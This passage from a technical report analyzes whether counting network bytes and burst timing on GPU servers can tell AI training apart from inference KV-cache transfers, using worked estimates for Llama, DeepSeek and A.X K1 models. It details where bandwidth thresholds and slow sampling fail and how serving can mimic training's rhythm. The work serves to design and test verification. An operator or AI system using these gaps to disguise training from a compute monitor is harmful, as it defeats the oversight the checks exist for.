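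The 28.6 gigabytes per second is also modeled. Yoon and Yu measured 33 prefill runs, used them to fit a formula for prefill time, and applied it to the trace. The figure describes demand while a migrated turn is in prefill, and the average over an hour would be lower. The network may also be unable to meet that demand. Zhang reports 190 gigabytes per second for Moonshot's transfer software on a server with eight 400-gigabit cards, or about 24 per card. At that speed, the network rather than the prefill time would determine the rate, and the cards would send at full speed until the cache had arrived.

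How often turns migrate depends on the scheduler. According to Yoon and Yu, Moonshot's Mooncake and DeepSeek's system pick the decode machine by load and send it the full cache every turn. When the llm-d developers ran coding-agent traces, about half of the cache on the decode side came from prefill machines. A scheduler can instead keep each session on the same decode machine. Even then, in Yoon and Yu's simulation, the machine no longer had the needed cache in memory for 7.6 percent of turns. An operator can switch between these policies in software, so a service's traffic could change by a large factor while its model, hardware and customers stay the same.

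### Figures from live services

Alibaba published a trace with its 2026 study of its production clusters, *Model-as-a-Service in the Wild*. Yoon and Yu analyzed one disaggregated application in the trace over a week. They averaged the transfer and prefill times for each hour, and in the median hour the transfer took 1.10 times as long as prefill. This supports the idea that cache transfers can keep a real network busy, but it doesn't give the number of bytes, and the transfer time may include waiting. The trace also shows that the least busy decode machine in a group changed from one five-minute window to the next 42 percent of the time, so a scheduler that follows the load would often move a session to a new machine.

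A different Alibaba trace, *Qwen Bailian Trace A*, makes it possible to estimate bytes. It summarizes two hours of a consumer chat service, with 43,058 requests, or about six per second. The mean prompt was 2,331 tokens, the median was 1,046, and 1 percent exceeded about 14,400. About 60 percent of the prompt text repeated earlier text and could have come from a prefix cache.

The table below applies this rate of six requests per second to three models. The agent rows use the median context and median new input from the coding-agent trace.

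| What the prefill side sends | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, whole prompt | 4.6 GB/s | 980 MB/s | 12 MB/s |
| Chat, new text only | 1.8 GB/s | 390 MB/s | 5 MB/s |
| Coding agent, whole context | 131 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 355 MB/s |
| Coding agent, new text only | 2.2 GB/s | 460 MB/s | 6 MB/s |

These estimates are rough. The agent rows treat medians as averages, and the last column again omits the sliding-window cache, which could be a large share of the total for short chats. The second row also assumes that the decode machines hold every repeated passage. But the differences between the figures are much larger than these errors. The highest is about 26,000 times the lowest for the same number of requests, so a verifier can't choose one number as the normal traffic of an inference service. Even the lowest is about five times the prototype's cap.

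### Compression and selective transfer

An operator can also reduce the traffic of an existing model. The simplest way is to store each number of the cache in one byte instead of two, which halves every transfer. Some methods use two bits per number instead of sixteen, which would cut the volume to about an eighth. *SmartGen* mentions one, called HACK, that computes directly on the two-bit numbers, so the decode machine doesn't have to convert them back.

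Other methods compress the cache before sending it and decompress it on arrival, which takes time at both ends. Yoon and Yu cite a result that sending the raw cache is faster once the network exceeds 50 to 110 Gbps. A cluster with 400-gigabit network cards is well above that, so its operator has little reason to compress. Operators have more reason to compress on rented servers with slow networks or between data centers, and they would also have more reason under a bandwidth cap.

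A system can also recompute part of the cache. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses an old prompt, its software runs the last window of tokens through the model again to closely approximate the sliding-window cache, so it doesn't need a saved copy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a negligible loss of quality. The caches the software keeps on disk or in server memory are about an eighth of the size of those for the smaller V4 model, so loading them over the network takes correspondingly less traffic.

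*SmartGen* sends the most heavily used parts of the cache first, so decode can begin before the rest arrives. Its developers find these parts before the service starts by running sample texts through the model to see which prompt positions it uses most. The prefill machine then pushes the entries at those positions first. The developers used rented servers on a 25-gigabit network, where sending the cache for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as prefill. They assumed that 75 percent of the prompt was in the prefix cache, so prefill was short for the same reason as in a coding agent's turn.

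The decode machine has to fetch any other entry it needs. In one test, after half of the cache had arrived in advance, 34 percent of the entries the model needed were still on the prefill machine, even with the best possible choice of which entries to send first. The method shortened the wait for the second token by a factor of up to 4.3, but it saves little or no traffic overall, because the prefill machine sends the remaining entries whenever the network is idle. A monitor that adds up bytes over an hour would record nearly the same total as for an ordinary transfer.

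## How many bytes training sends over the same links

In the examples so far, a prefill server with eight GPUs sends between less than half a gigabit and about 60 gigabits per second. A training server uses the same network cards mainly for pipeline traffic between successive groups of layers and for synchronizing gradients between copies of the model. An inspector can estimate both from a few settings that developers often publish: the model's width and number of parameters, the batch size, the number of GPUs, and how the work is divided among them.

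### Pipeline activations

Between two layers, the model represents each token as a single vector, and the length of that vector is the model's width. If the next layer is on another server, the first server has to send one vector for every token:

tokens × width × bytes per number

The backward pass computes the gradients and sends a vector of the same size back for each token. A server in the middle of the pipeline therefore sends two vectors per token, an activation to the next stage and a gradient to the previous one, and receives two.

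Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so at two bytes per number each token's activation vector takes 32 KiB. The same token's KV cache takes 504 KiB, nearly 16 times as much, because it holds keys and values from all 126 layers. Prefill also processes tokens about three times as fast as training on the same hardware, because training adds a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. But in training, many servers share the work of one copy of the model. With 16 servers in a pipeline, each boundary between servers carries 16 times as many tokens per second as one server could process alone. These differences partly cancel out, so it isn't obvious which flow is larger.

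### Gradient synchronization

In the usual method of combining gradients, each of the N copies of the model takes charge of one Nth of the parameters. The servers first pass their gradients around and add them up, so that each copy ends up with the finished sum for its own share (reduce-scatter). Each copy updates the weights in its share, and the servers then pass the new weights around until everyone has all of them (all-gather). For one training step, each server sends about this many bytes and receives the same number:

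parameters on the server × (bytes per gradient + bytes per weight) × (N − 1)/N

This formula doesn't include the number of tokens, so a server exchanges the same amount of data after a small batch as after a large one. A larger batch makes the step longer, which lowers the average rate.

### A worked example from 2024

Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate both flows. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main phase of training used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta split every layer across the eight GPUs of a server (tensor parallelism), which kept the traffic from splitting layers on NVLink. It divided the layers among 16 servers, which together held one copy of the model, and ran 128 copies. Each step processed 16.8 million tokens, or 131,072 per copy, and each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second.

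Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one step needed about 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. At the cluster's rate of 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, a step lasted about 6.2 seconds.

In that time, 131,072 vectors of 32 KiB crossed each stage boundary in each direction, for a total of 4.3 gigabytes each way at an average of 5.5 Gbps. If every server had held one unbroken block of layers, a server in the middle would have sent 11 Gbps and received 11 Gbps.

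Meta's pipeline was more complicated than that. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that each server ran several separate pieces of the model (virtual stages) to reduce the time servers spent waiting for one another. Each piece contained a single layer, and the next layer was always on a different server. The 126 layers, plus one piece for the model's input and one for its output, make 128 pieces, or eight per server. Data crossed the network after every piece, so pipeline traffic was about eight times as high as it would be with one piece per server, at 88 Gbps in each direction. An inspector who knew only that the pipeline had 16 stages would underestimate the traffic by that factor.

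For gradient synchronization, each server held one sixteenth of the model, or 25.3 billion parameters. Meta used four bytes per number for gradients and two for its other communication. That makes about 151 gigabytes per step, or 194 Gbps in each direction. Two-byte gradients would have reduced the rate to 129 Gbps.

A server therefore sent about 282 Gbps on average, 88 for the pipeline and 194 for gradients. Chu and colleagues don't give these rates, but they describe the two volumes as comparable, which is consistent with gradient traffic being 2.2 times pipeline traffic. The average was about 9 percent of the 3,200 Gbps that the server's eight network cards could carry. Training servers also save checkpoints to storage, but at up to 4 gigabytes per GPU, one checkpoint adds at most as much data as about 1.3 seconds of gradient traffic.

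These are rates at the server's own network cards, and a monitor higher in the network would record less. Meta's cluster is divided into blocks of 3,072 GPUs, with much less bandwidth between blocks than inside them. One block has room for 24 complete copies of the model, and if each copy is kept within a block, no pipeline traffic needs to leave it. Most of the gradient exchange can stay within the block too. If servers pass gradients around a ring and the software makes nearby servers neighbors in that ring, only one server in 24 sends its data to another block. The traffic leaving the block would then average about 8 Gbps per server. A prefill server that sends its caches to decode machines in a different block could easily exceed that.

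### A mixture-of-experts model from 2026

Most recently described large models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of parameters active for that token, but the copies of the model still have to synchronize all the parameters.

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active per token, and a width of 7,168. The company trained it on 1,024 H200 GPUs in batches of 67 million tokens. It split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over the eight GPUs of one server, so the 1,024 GPUs held eight copies of the model. Each copy processed 8.4 million tokens per step, 64 times as many as a copy of Llama.

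The speed is less certain because SK Telecom planned for 384 trillion operations per second on each GPU but measured 261 before it switched to 8-bit arithmetic. At those speeds, a step would have taken 34 to 50 seconds. If each server held one unbroken block of layers, pipeline traffic would be 39 to 57 Gbps in each direction. Each server held about 32 billion parameters, so gradient synchronization would be 18 to 40 Gbps, depending on the speed and on whether each gradient took two or four bytes.

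Unlike in Llama's training, pipeline traffic was larger than gradient traffic. A server also sent much less in total, between 57 and 97 Gbps.

### Training and prefill side by side

The table shows how much an eight-GPU server sends on average, in Gbps. The training rows are calculated from the published settings. The cache rates for MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and the hybrid models are Moonshot's measurements for 32K-token prompts in *Prefill-as-a-Service*. The hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers. The calculation for Llama's prefill assumes the same speed per GPU as in training.

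| Server's work | Pipeline | Gradients | KV cache | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs | 88 | 194 | – | 282 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs | 95 | 103 | – | 198 |
| Training A.X K1 on 1,024 GPUs | 39–57 | 18–40 | – | 57–97 |
| Prefill, MiniMax-M2.5 | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| Prefill, Qwen3-235B | – | – | 33 | 33 |
| Prefill, DeepSeek-R1 (LMSYS deployment) | – | – | 29 | 29 |
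| Prefill, Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | 16 | 16 |
| Prefill, four hybrid models | – | – | 2.6–8.3 | 2.6–8.3 |

Whether KV-cache transfers send more than training depends on the training run and its pipeline. For Llama with the simple pipeline figure of 11 Gbps, models with full attention in every layer roughly send more than the pipeline and less than gradient synchronization, while hybrid models send less than both. With the pipeline Meta actually ran, at 88 Gbps, every cache rate in the table is below both training flows. Compared with A.X K1's training, MiniMax-M2.5's caches exceed the pipeline and gradient flows taken separately, while Qwen3-235B's fall within the gradient range and just below the pipeline range.

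Only the statement about hybrid models holds for all three training rows. The gap between those models and A.X K1's lowest estimate is about a factor of seven, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated a factor of 100,000 between inference and training.

A byte counter also can't separate pipeline traffic from gradients, since both go through the same cards. The relevant column for a check on volume is therefore the last one, where MiniMax-M2.5's 60 Gbps falls inside the range for A.X K1.

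### Batch size and the number of copies

Dividing one training formula by the other shows what determines the order. With one server per stage and two-byte activations, the ratio of gradient traffic to pipeline traffic is approximately:

(parameters per server × bytes exchanged per parameter) ÷ (4 × width × tokens per copy × virtual stages per server)

GPU speed does not affect which flow is larger, because faster chips shorten the step and raise both rates by the same factor.

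The number of tokens each model copy processes per step varies the most. Meta trained Llama on 8,192 GPUs in one phase and 16,384 in another, with the same batch size. The smaller configuration had 64 copies, each processing twice as many tokens per step as in the larger one, and its gradient and pipeline traffic were nearly equal. Doubling the number of GPUs nearly doubled the gradient rate per server and left pipeline traffic almost unchanged.

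Developers often add GPUs without enlarging the batch to match. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that in tests on a 352-billion-parameter model, adding GPUs while keeping the batch at 720 sequences reduced the share of the GPUs' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic from 32.5 to 27.9 percent. More frequent synchronization may be part of the reason, although smaller batches per copy of the model also leave the pipeline idle for longer. SK Telecom later expanded its run to 1,536 GPUs and raised the batch only to about 75 million tokens. At the planned speed and with four-byte gradients, this would have increased gradient traffic from 40 to 57 Gbps per server, the same as pipeline traffic.

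The order can even change during a single run. SK Telecom started training with batches one-eighth of their later size and enlarged them gradually over the first 295 billion tokens. If the GPUs ran at the same speed throughout, synchronization initially took about 150 to 320 Gbps per server, well above pipeline traffic. An inspector who measured the run in its first days and again a month later would get very different averages.

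Mixture-of-experts models especially need large batches. If A.X K1 had used only as many tokens per copy as Llama did, it would have synchronized 64 times as often, at between 1,200 and 2,600 Gbps per server. By contrast, low-communication training methods synchronize only once in many steps, which can make gradient traffic very small.

### Model size and hardware

A larger model doesn't necessarily mean more traffic per server. A server's memory limits how many parameters it can hold, so engineers spread a larger model over more servers. A fixed number of GPUs then holds fewer copies of the model, and each step takes longer with the same batch. As a result, gradient traffic per server falls, while pipeline traffic changes little or rises with the model's width.

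Servers with more memory have the opposite effect. SK Telecom trained its next model on B200 GPUs, which have more memory than H200s. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the extra memory allowed it to cut the pipeline from 16 stages to 8, with two virtual stages on each. If the model, batch and speed had stayed the same, each server would have held twice as many parameters, and gradient traffic would have roughly doubled. Pipeline traffic would have stayed the same, because each copy of the model would have processed half as many tokens per second, but each token's data would have crossed the network twice as often per stage.

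Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes a bandwidth limit, includes a more extreme example in an appendix that the company generated with an AI research tool. The appendix considers a hypothetical model with 60 trillion parameters, trained on groups of 36 NVIDIA racks with 72 GPUs per rack, and uses the same pipeline formula as above. Without a bandwidth limit, its assumptions imply about 25 Gbps of pipeline traffic and 320 Gbps of gradients for every eight GPUs. Gradient traffic is larger because the racks hold so many parameters and each copy of the model processes only 4 million tokens per step. The real balance would depend heavily on the number of tokens per step, which is a guess because nobody has tried such a run.

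Training without pipeline parallelism produces no pipeline traffic to compare with a KV-cache transfer. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained this way on H200 servers and recommends the approach when GPUs have enough memory and the batch is small.

Meta considered this option for Llama and rejected it. Each server would have had to fetch the whole model's weights from the others during the forward pass and again during the backward pass, then exchange gradients for the whole model. At the same pace and precision, that would have taken about 4,200 Gbps per server, more than the 3,200 Gbps its network cards could carry. Chu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the arithmetic done per transferred byte with what an H100 and its network card can sustain. Using a pipeline or not can therefore change a training server's traffic more than tenfold.

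### Traffic that the two formulas leave out

Each token travels to its experts and back at every layer whose experts are on several servers. In training, the backward pass repeats both trips. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 of these exchanges in each forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. An exchange of 200 megabytes takes about 4 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

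Spreading a layer's experts over more than one server can easily produce more traffic than the pipeline. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters, with 16 pipeline stages and with each layer's experts spread over 16 GPUs. On ordinary eight-GPU servers, each stage would occupy two servers. If nearly every token needs at least one expert on the other server, and the software sends the token's vector there only once per layer, a stage with three expert layers would send about six times as much for the experts as for a simple pipeline. *Dion3* doesn't give the number of copies of the model, so gradient traffic can't be calculated for comparison.

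SK Telecom avoided this traffic in both of its models by keeping each layer's experts within one server, where the exchange goes over NVLink. Serving can also produce this traffic, as in DeepSeek's large decode units, where tokens travel between servers to reach their experts. An inspector therefore can't tell from this traffic alone whether a model is being trained.

Training can also send keys and values between servers. In the last phase of Llama's training, which used sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta divided each sequence among 16 servers. At every layer, each server collected the keys and values it lacked from the others. Chu and colleagues put the volume of this traffic close to that of the pipeline traffic. An inspector who captured some of it would find the same kind of data as in a KV cache transfer.

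### Where a threshold on the average fails

The cache rates in the table are for prefill servers that are always busy and handle new prompts of moderate length. Coding agents can temporarily raise them far above the training rates. In Yoon and Yu's model of Llama 3.1 70B, a session that moves to a new decode machine requires 229 Gbps from each GPU during a typical prefill. Two such GPUs would send more than a whole Llama training server does on average. A training job that runs for only a tenth of the day has a daily average one-tenth as high. For A.X K1, that would be 6 to 10 Gbps per server, close to the cache rate of the busiest hybrid model.

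A verifier who set the threshold at 50 Gbps per server would wrongly flag the prefill of MiniMax-M2.5 as training. Raising the threshold to 100 Gbps would avoid that error, but the verifier would then miss the training of A.X K1.

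## How the transfers are spaced in time

A prefill server and a training server can send the same number of bytes over an hour, but their traffic usually looks different over a few seconds. A prefill server sends when users' requests arrive, while a training server repeats the same exchange thousands of times a day. How much of this difference an inspector can see depends on how the serving software schedules its transfers and how often the inspector reads the counters.

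### One transfer from start to finish

Prefilling a 64K-token prompt for Llama 3.1 70B takes about 4.6 seconds on a server with eight H100 GPUs, if the GPUs run at the speed Meta reached in training. Each GPU in this example has its own 400-gigabit network card. The cache is 21.5 gigabytes, or 268 megabytes for each of the model's 80 layers.

With layer-wise streaming, the first layer's cache is ready after about 58 milliseconds. Each card sends an eighth of it, or 34 megabytes, which takes 0.7 milliseconds at full speed. The cards are then idle for about 57 milliseconds until the next layer is ready. This happens 80 times, and the last piece arrives less than a millisecond after prefill ends. The network carries short, evenly spaced bursts of equal size, at an average of 37 Gbps.

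Some models produce bursts of unequal size. For the same prompt length, Gemma 4 31B produces 50 bursts of 17 megabytes from its sliding-window layers and 10 bursts of 537 megabytes from its full-attention layers.

With a pull transfer, the cards send nothing for 4.6 seconds and then send the whole cache in about 54 milliseconds. The user has to wait for the whole transfer. Yoon and Yu confirmed this on two H100 GPUs by adding artificial delays. A delay that began after prefill lengthened the wait for the first token by 0.95 to 1.12 times the length of the delay. A delay that began when the system admitted the request made no difference as long as it was shorter than prefill. According to *RAPID-Serve*, vLLM recomputes the first token on the decode machine once the cache has arrived, so the user sees nothing until the transfer is over.

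Prefill machines often process a long prompt in chunks, which Yoon and Yu limit to 2,048 tokens. Each chunk passes through all 80 layers before the next one starts, so the example prompt needs 32 passes. If the software sends each layer's cache as soon as it is ready, it sends 2,560 bursts of 8.4 megabytes. The bursts are about 1.1 milliseconds apart at the beginning and 2.5 milliseconds apart at the end, because the model compares later chunks with more earlier tokens. If the software waits for each chunk to finish, it sends 32 bursts of 671 megabytes, roughly 90 to 200 milliseconds apart.

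The transfer for a coding agent's turn is spaced differently because most of the cache exists before prefill begins. The prefill machine can start sending the old part immediately and send the new tokens' cache as each layer finishes. In Yoon and Yu's median turn, four GPUs need 176 milliseconds for prefill and have 22 gigabytes to send. At 45 gigabytes per second per card, sending takes about 121 milliseconds and is almost continuous. At half that bandwidth, it takes 243 milliseconds and continues for 67 milliseconds after prefill ends.

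Depending on the software settings and the state of the prefix cache, the same model on the same server can therefore produce evenly spaced bursts, one large block after a silence, or a nearly continuous stream.

### How long a flow lasts

Lin and colleagues calculate that a 48 GB cache, the cache for 100,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, fills a 400 Gbps link for 960 milliseconds. The cache's exact size is 52 GB, which takes slightly over a second, or about 130 milliseconds if eight cards share the work. In their simulation of the much smaller Llama 3 8B, caches range from 125 MB to 6.7 GB and average 1.6 GB. At 100 Gbps, the smallest takes at least 10 milliseconds, the average 128 and the largest 536.

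An RDMA flow has almost no pauses while there is data to send. The software gives the network card the location and length of a block of memory, and the card then sends the packets one after another at a pace set by its hardware. In layer-wise streaming, the pauses occur between blocks, when the next layer's cache has not been computed yet.

Real transfers can take much longer than these minimum times. For *Performance Comparison Of Transport Mechanisms For LLM KVCache Transfers*, Hadi Salim, Bitar and colleagues sent simulated caches between two servers over a 100 Gbps link. A single RDMA connection on their Intel card reached at most 45 Gbps, and it slowed as prompts got longer. They don't know whether this is a flaw or a design choice, and other manufacturers' cards may behave differently.

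A transfer can take even longer when flows collide on the same network path. Two servers on different leaf switches can usually reach each other through any of several spine switches. Under equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP), the leaf switch chooses a spine by hashing the packet's addresses and ports, so all packets of a flow take the same path. ECMP ignores the size of the flow, so several large caches can end up on one spine while others are nearly idle. Some load-balancing methods wait for a flow to pause before moving it to another path, but RDMA flows rarely pause.

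Lin and colleagues simulated KV-cache transfers between one prefill server and one decode server, connected through four spines with 100 Gbps links. At 25 requests per second, the transfers need about 320 Gbps of the spines' combined 400 Gbps. The busiest spine still had up to 18 flows at once. If 18 flows shared a link equally throughout, an average cache would take 2.3 seconds to transfer, compared with 0.128 seconds on an otherwise idle link. Choosing a free path for each transfer when it started reduced the mean duration by 27 percent.

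How much collisions delay transfers depends on the network. In Yoon and Yu's simulations, switches that choose paths according to current load avoided nearly all of the delay, even on a network with much less bandwidth between racks than inside them. Training flows can collide too, and Lin and colleagues report that both Meta and Alibaba kept ECMP in their training networks and worked around its weaknesses. An inspector can therefore learn little from how long a burst lasts. The number of bytes in it is more informative, because collisions don't change it.

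### Many requests over a day

Lin and colleagues assume that requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Even under this simple assumption, the gaps between requests are very uneven. At six requests per second, the rate in the Alibaba chat trace, a tenth of the gaps would be shorter than 18 milliseconds and another tenth would be longer than 380 milliseconds.

Production services are less regular than that. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Prompts ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, which for Llama 3.1 70B would produce caches from 33 megabytes to 33 gigabytes. Many of the models received only occasional requests, and the lengths of successive gaps between requests were often correlated, so short gaps probably came in runs.

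If every step in a coding agent's session needs a transfer, the session sends a cache roughly every six seconds while the agent is working and nothing while the user reads and types. The six-second estimate comes from sessions that SyFI collected, in which the model's part of a step took a median of 5.7 seconds and a tool call 0.3 seconds. The median wait for the user was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of these waits were longer than 20 minutes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) likewise found, in 24-hour traces of three deployed agents, that sessions were idle for far longer than they were running.

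Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied 761 million model calls by GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the first week of June 2026. The agent's own loop started 87 percent of them. An average turn, meaning everything the agent does after one user message, contained 6.6 calls.

The pauses also affect the shape of the next transfer. Within a turn, an average of 90 percent of Copilot's prompt text came from the prefix cache. The share fell to 55 percent from one turn to the next, and to 8 percent after a switch to a different model. When the old cache is gone, prefill takes much longer, and layer-wise streaming spreads the transfer over that time. In SyFI's trace, steps with fewer than 1,000 tokens in the prefix cache had a median new input of 78,000 tokens for Claude Code and 124,000 for Codex. For steps with more than 32,000 cached tokens, the median was under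 1,000. A prefill machine that serves agents therefore alternates between slow series of bursts when little is cached and short, dense blocks when most of the prompt is.

Demand also varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Copilot's traffic in working hours was four to five times its baseline, and it fell at night and on the weekend. All of this data came from the United States, and a service with users around the world would probably have a flatter curve. Nixon and colleagues found the same cycles throughout their year of data. Over that year, daily requests peaked in late summer and fall and then declined, while prompts grew longer and answers shorter. An inspector therefore couldn't assume that a service's normal pattern in spring still applied in winter.

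These traces record when requests arrived and how long the prompts were, but not network traffic. In a disaggregated service, the cache transfers depend on arrival times and prompt lengths, though queues and the choice of decode machine also affect their exact timing.

### The rhythm of a training run

*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the predictable, periodic traffic of training with the bursty transfers of inference. It is a draft procedure for testing networks and contains no measurements. Meta's published settings for Llama 3.1 405B give an idea of the rhythm in practice.

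In the run on 16,384 GPUs, each copy of the model processed 131,072 tokens per 6.2-second step. That is 16 micro-batches if each is one sequence of 8,192 tokens. Every micro-batch passed through each of a server's eight pieces of the model once forward and once backward. A server in the middle of the pipeline therefore sent 128 activations and 128 gradients per step, all the same size, or one of each every 48 milliseconds on average.

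Synchronizing gradients moves 151 gigabytes per step through the server's eight cards, which takes at least 0.38 seconds at full speed. Training software can start the exchange while the GPUs are still computing, which spreads the burst over a longer time at a lower data rate. The burst still recurs at the same interval, because the copies must finish the exchange before they can start the next step with new weights. At 6.2 seconds per step, that is about 14,000 bursts a day, and large runs continue for weeks.

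The interval varies between runs. A.X K1's steps took an estimated 34 to 50 seconds, but only about four to six seconds at the start of the run, when batches were smaller.

### When the messages are the same size

For the two Llama models, an inspector can't reliably tell cache transfers from training traffic by message size. One layer's cache for 65,536 tokens of the 70B model takes up 268 megabytes, at 4 KiB per token. The activations for a micro-batch of 8,192 tokens in the 405B model are the same size, at 32 KiB per token. If eight GPUs each send an eighth of the data, the message sizes per GPU also match.

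| | Prefill with layer-wise streaming, Llama 3.1 70B | Training, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one message | 268 MB | 268 MB |
| Share of each card | 34 MB | 34 MB |
| Messages sent | 80 per prompt | 256 per step |
| Average spacing | 58 ms | 24 ms |
| Return flow | Almost none | Equal amount |
| What comes next | A pause, or a prompt that is usually of a different length | 151 GB of synchronization traffic, then the same sequence again |

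The number and spacing of the messages differ here, but software settings can change both. With one unbroken block of layers per server, Llama's training would have sent only 32 messages per step, about 190 milliseconds apart. Serving software that processes the prompt in chunks would send thousands of smaller messages instead of 80.

Regularity is harder to change without slowing one of the two jobs. If the next user sends a prompt of 16,384 tokens, each layer's cache is 67 megabytes and the messages are about 10 milliseconds apart. A prompt of a different length changes both the size and the spacing. In training, every step repeats the same sizes in nearly the same order and ends with the synchronization burst. An inspector who watches only one prompt, or only part of one training step, sees equal messages at even intervals either way. A recording of 20 seconds would cover three of Llama's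 steps, or at least four 16,384-token prompts if the server is busy. A.X K1's steps are longer and would need a recording of about two minutes.

The network also doesn't mark where one layer's cache ends and the next begins. Serving software stores the cache in small blocks and can send them separately or together. Calabria and colleagues ask for test messages of 4 kilobytes to 256 megabytes. The inspector has to infer where each burst starts and ends from the pauses around it, which requires frequent measurements.

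### What slow sampling hides

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a small but real training job on two servers with two GPUs each. Their monitor read the network counters every 15 seconds, and their graphs show five-minute averages. The training traffic appears as a flat line at around 2 gigabytes per second. They expect the true signal to be a series of spikes close to the link's full speed of 12.5 gigabytes per second, but their monitor was too slow to record them. The inference traffic appears as occasional spikes. Readings every millisecond would probably show bursts in both kinds of traffic.

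A calculation for Llama 3.1 405B shows how averaging hides the training step. If the synchronization traffic comes in one burst per step and the pipeline traffic is even, a 15-second reading includes two or three bursts, because 15 seconds is about 2.4 steps. The readings jump between roughly 250 and 330 Gbps, so a perfectly regular process looks slightly irregular. A five-minute average includes 48 or 49 bursts and varies by less than 2 percent.

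The busy prefill server in the earlier example also produces a nearly flat line. It averages 37 Gbps during a 64K-token prompt and about 52 Gbps during a 16K-token prompt, and a five-minute average combines dozens of prompts. The inspector can then tell the two flat lines apart only by their heights, which can be the same, as A.X K1 and MiniMax-M2.5 show.

To detect a repeating pattern, an inspector needs at least two readings per repetition. For Llama's steps, that means taking a reading at least every three seconds. A.X K1's steps are just long enough for 15-second readings. Readings that contain a burst would be about 100 to 150 Gbps, compared with 39 to 57 Gbps for pipeline traffic alone. A five-minute average would hide these steps as well.

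| Time between readings | What an inspector can still see |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | Individual layers' caches and micro-batches, and the pauses between them |
| 100 milliseconds | Large pull transfers and synchronization bursts |
| 1 second | Llama's training steps, and the start and end of long prompts |
| 15 seconds | Training steps longer than 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | Daily cycles and long interruptions |

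The counters are running totals, so infrequent readings still count every byte but don't show exactly when the card sent it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose to take readings every 15 seconds because ready-made monitoring software works at that speed. They expect that taking readings every millisecond would need custom software, and that synchronizing different servers' clocks to the millisecond could be a project in itself. Lin and colleagues' method, by contrast, assumes that servers' clocks agree to within a few microseconds, which they consider achievable with an existing protocol on ordinary data-center networks.

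The amount of data is manageable. If each of a server's eight cards reports two eight-byte totals every millisecond, the server produces about 11 gigabytes of readings a day. An inspector could instead record one minute per hour, at random times. Each recording would take less than 8 megabytes and capture nine or ten of Llama's steps. One-second readings would produce even less data and would show the steps of both training runs, so they are probably the better starting point. Millisecond readings would then be necessary only for servers whose pattern remained unclear.

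### Regular serving and irregular training

Serving can be as steady as training when users don't determine its timing. Suppose a company runs 80,000 documents of 8,192 tokens each through Llama 3.1 70B overnight. The prefill server repeats the same series of 80 bursts, each 34 megabytes, about every 0.4 seconds. Operators can also remove the daily cycle by running such work at night, when few users are active. The traffic still lacks the large synchronization burst, but so would a training run with little gradient traffic, at least an obvious one.

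A long queue of requests has a similar effect. But when the prompts are new, a busy prefill machine doesn't keep every link full. Hadi Salim and colleagues conclude that it does, because a GPU always produces cache faster than the network can carry it, but their assumed times per layer add up to only about 5 milliseconds for 30,000 tokens of Gemma 4 31B. The arithmetic alone would take about 0.9 seconds at the 16-bit peak speed they list for an H100. In that time the GPU produces 3.3 gigabytes of cache, or 28 Gbps, which leaves a 100 Gbps link idle most of the time.

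Their conclusion is much closer to the truth for coding agents, whose prefill machines already hold most of the cache. At the 32.5 gigabytes per second that Yoon and Yu measured on a 400-gigabit card, sending the median turn's cache takes 168 of the 176 milliseconds of prefill. If every turn goes to a new decode machine, a queue of such turns would keep the cards sending almost continuously, and even millisecond readings would be nearly flat. The inspector would have to look for other differences, such as the return flow.

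Training traffic is less regular than a calculation from the job's settings suggests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After each one, the traffic stops until the engineers or their software restart the job from a checkpoint. Meta's training speed also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat, but this daily swing is far smaller than Copilot's.

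Differences in document length can make the spacing of micro-batches uneven. If each token may attend only to its own document, a sequence of many short documents requires less computation than one long document of the same total length. The activations are the same size in both cases, but the time between transfers varies. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, makes the timing even less regular because the answers differ in length and the training software may have to wait for the slowest one.

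Low-communication training sends data in bursts at regular but long intervals. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test of such a method, the two servers synchronized once every 500 steps. At Llama's pace of 6.2 seconds per step, that would be one burst about every 52 minutes. One-minute recordings at random times would usually miss the bursts, and an inspector would need several hours of continuous readings to see that they are evenly spaced.

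## Which way the bytes flow and between which machines

In a simple service, a prefill server sends large caches and receives little more than text. Hadi Salim and colleagues accurately call this kind of cache transfer a "bulk unidirectional movement". A training server usually receives about as much as it sends, so direction could separate the two when their volumes are the same. But in some serving systems the prefill servers receive almost as much cache as they send, and some training servers send far more than they receive.

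### The direction ratio of one server

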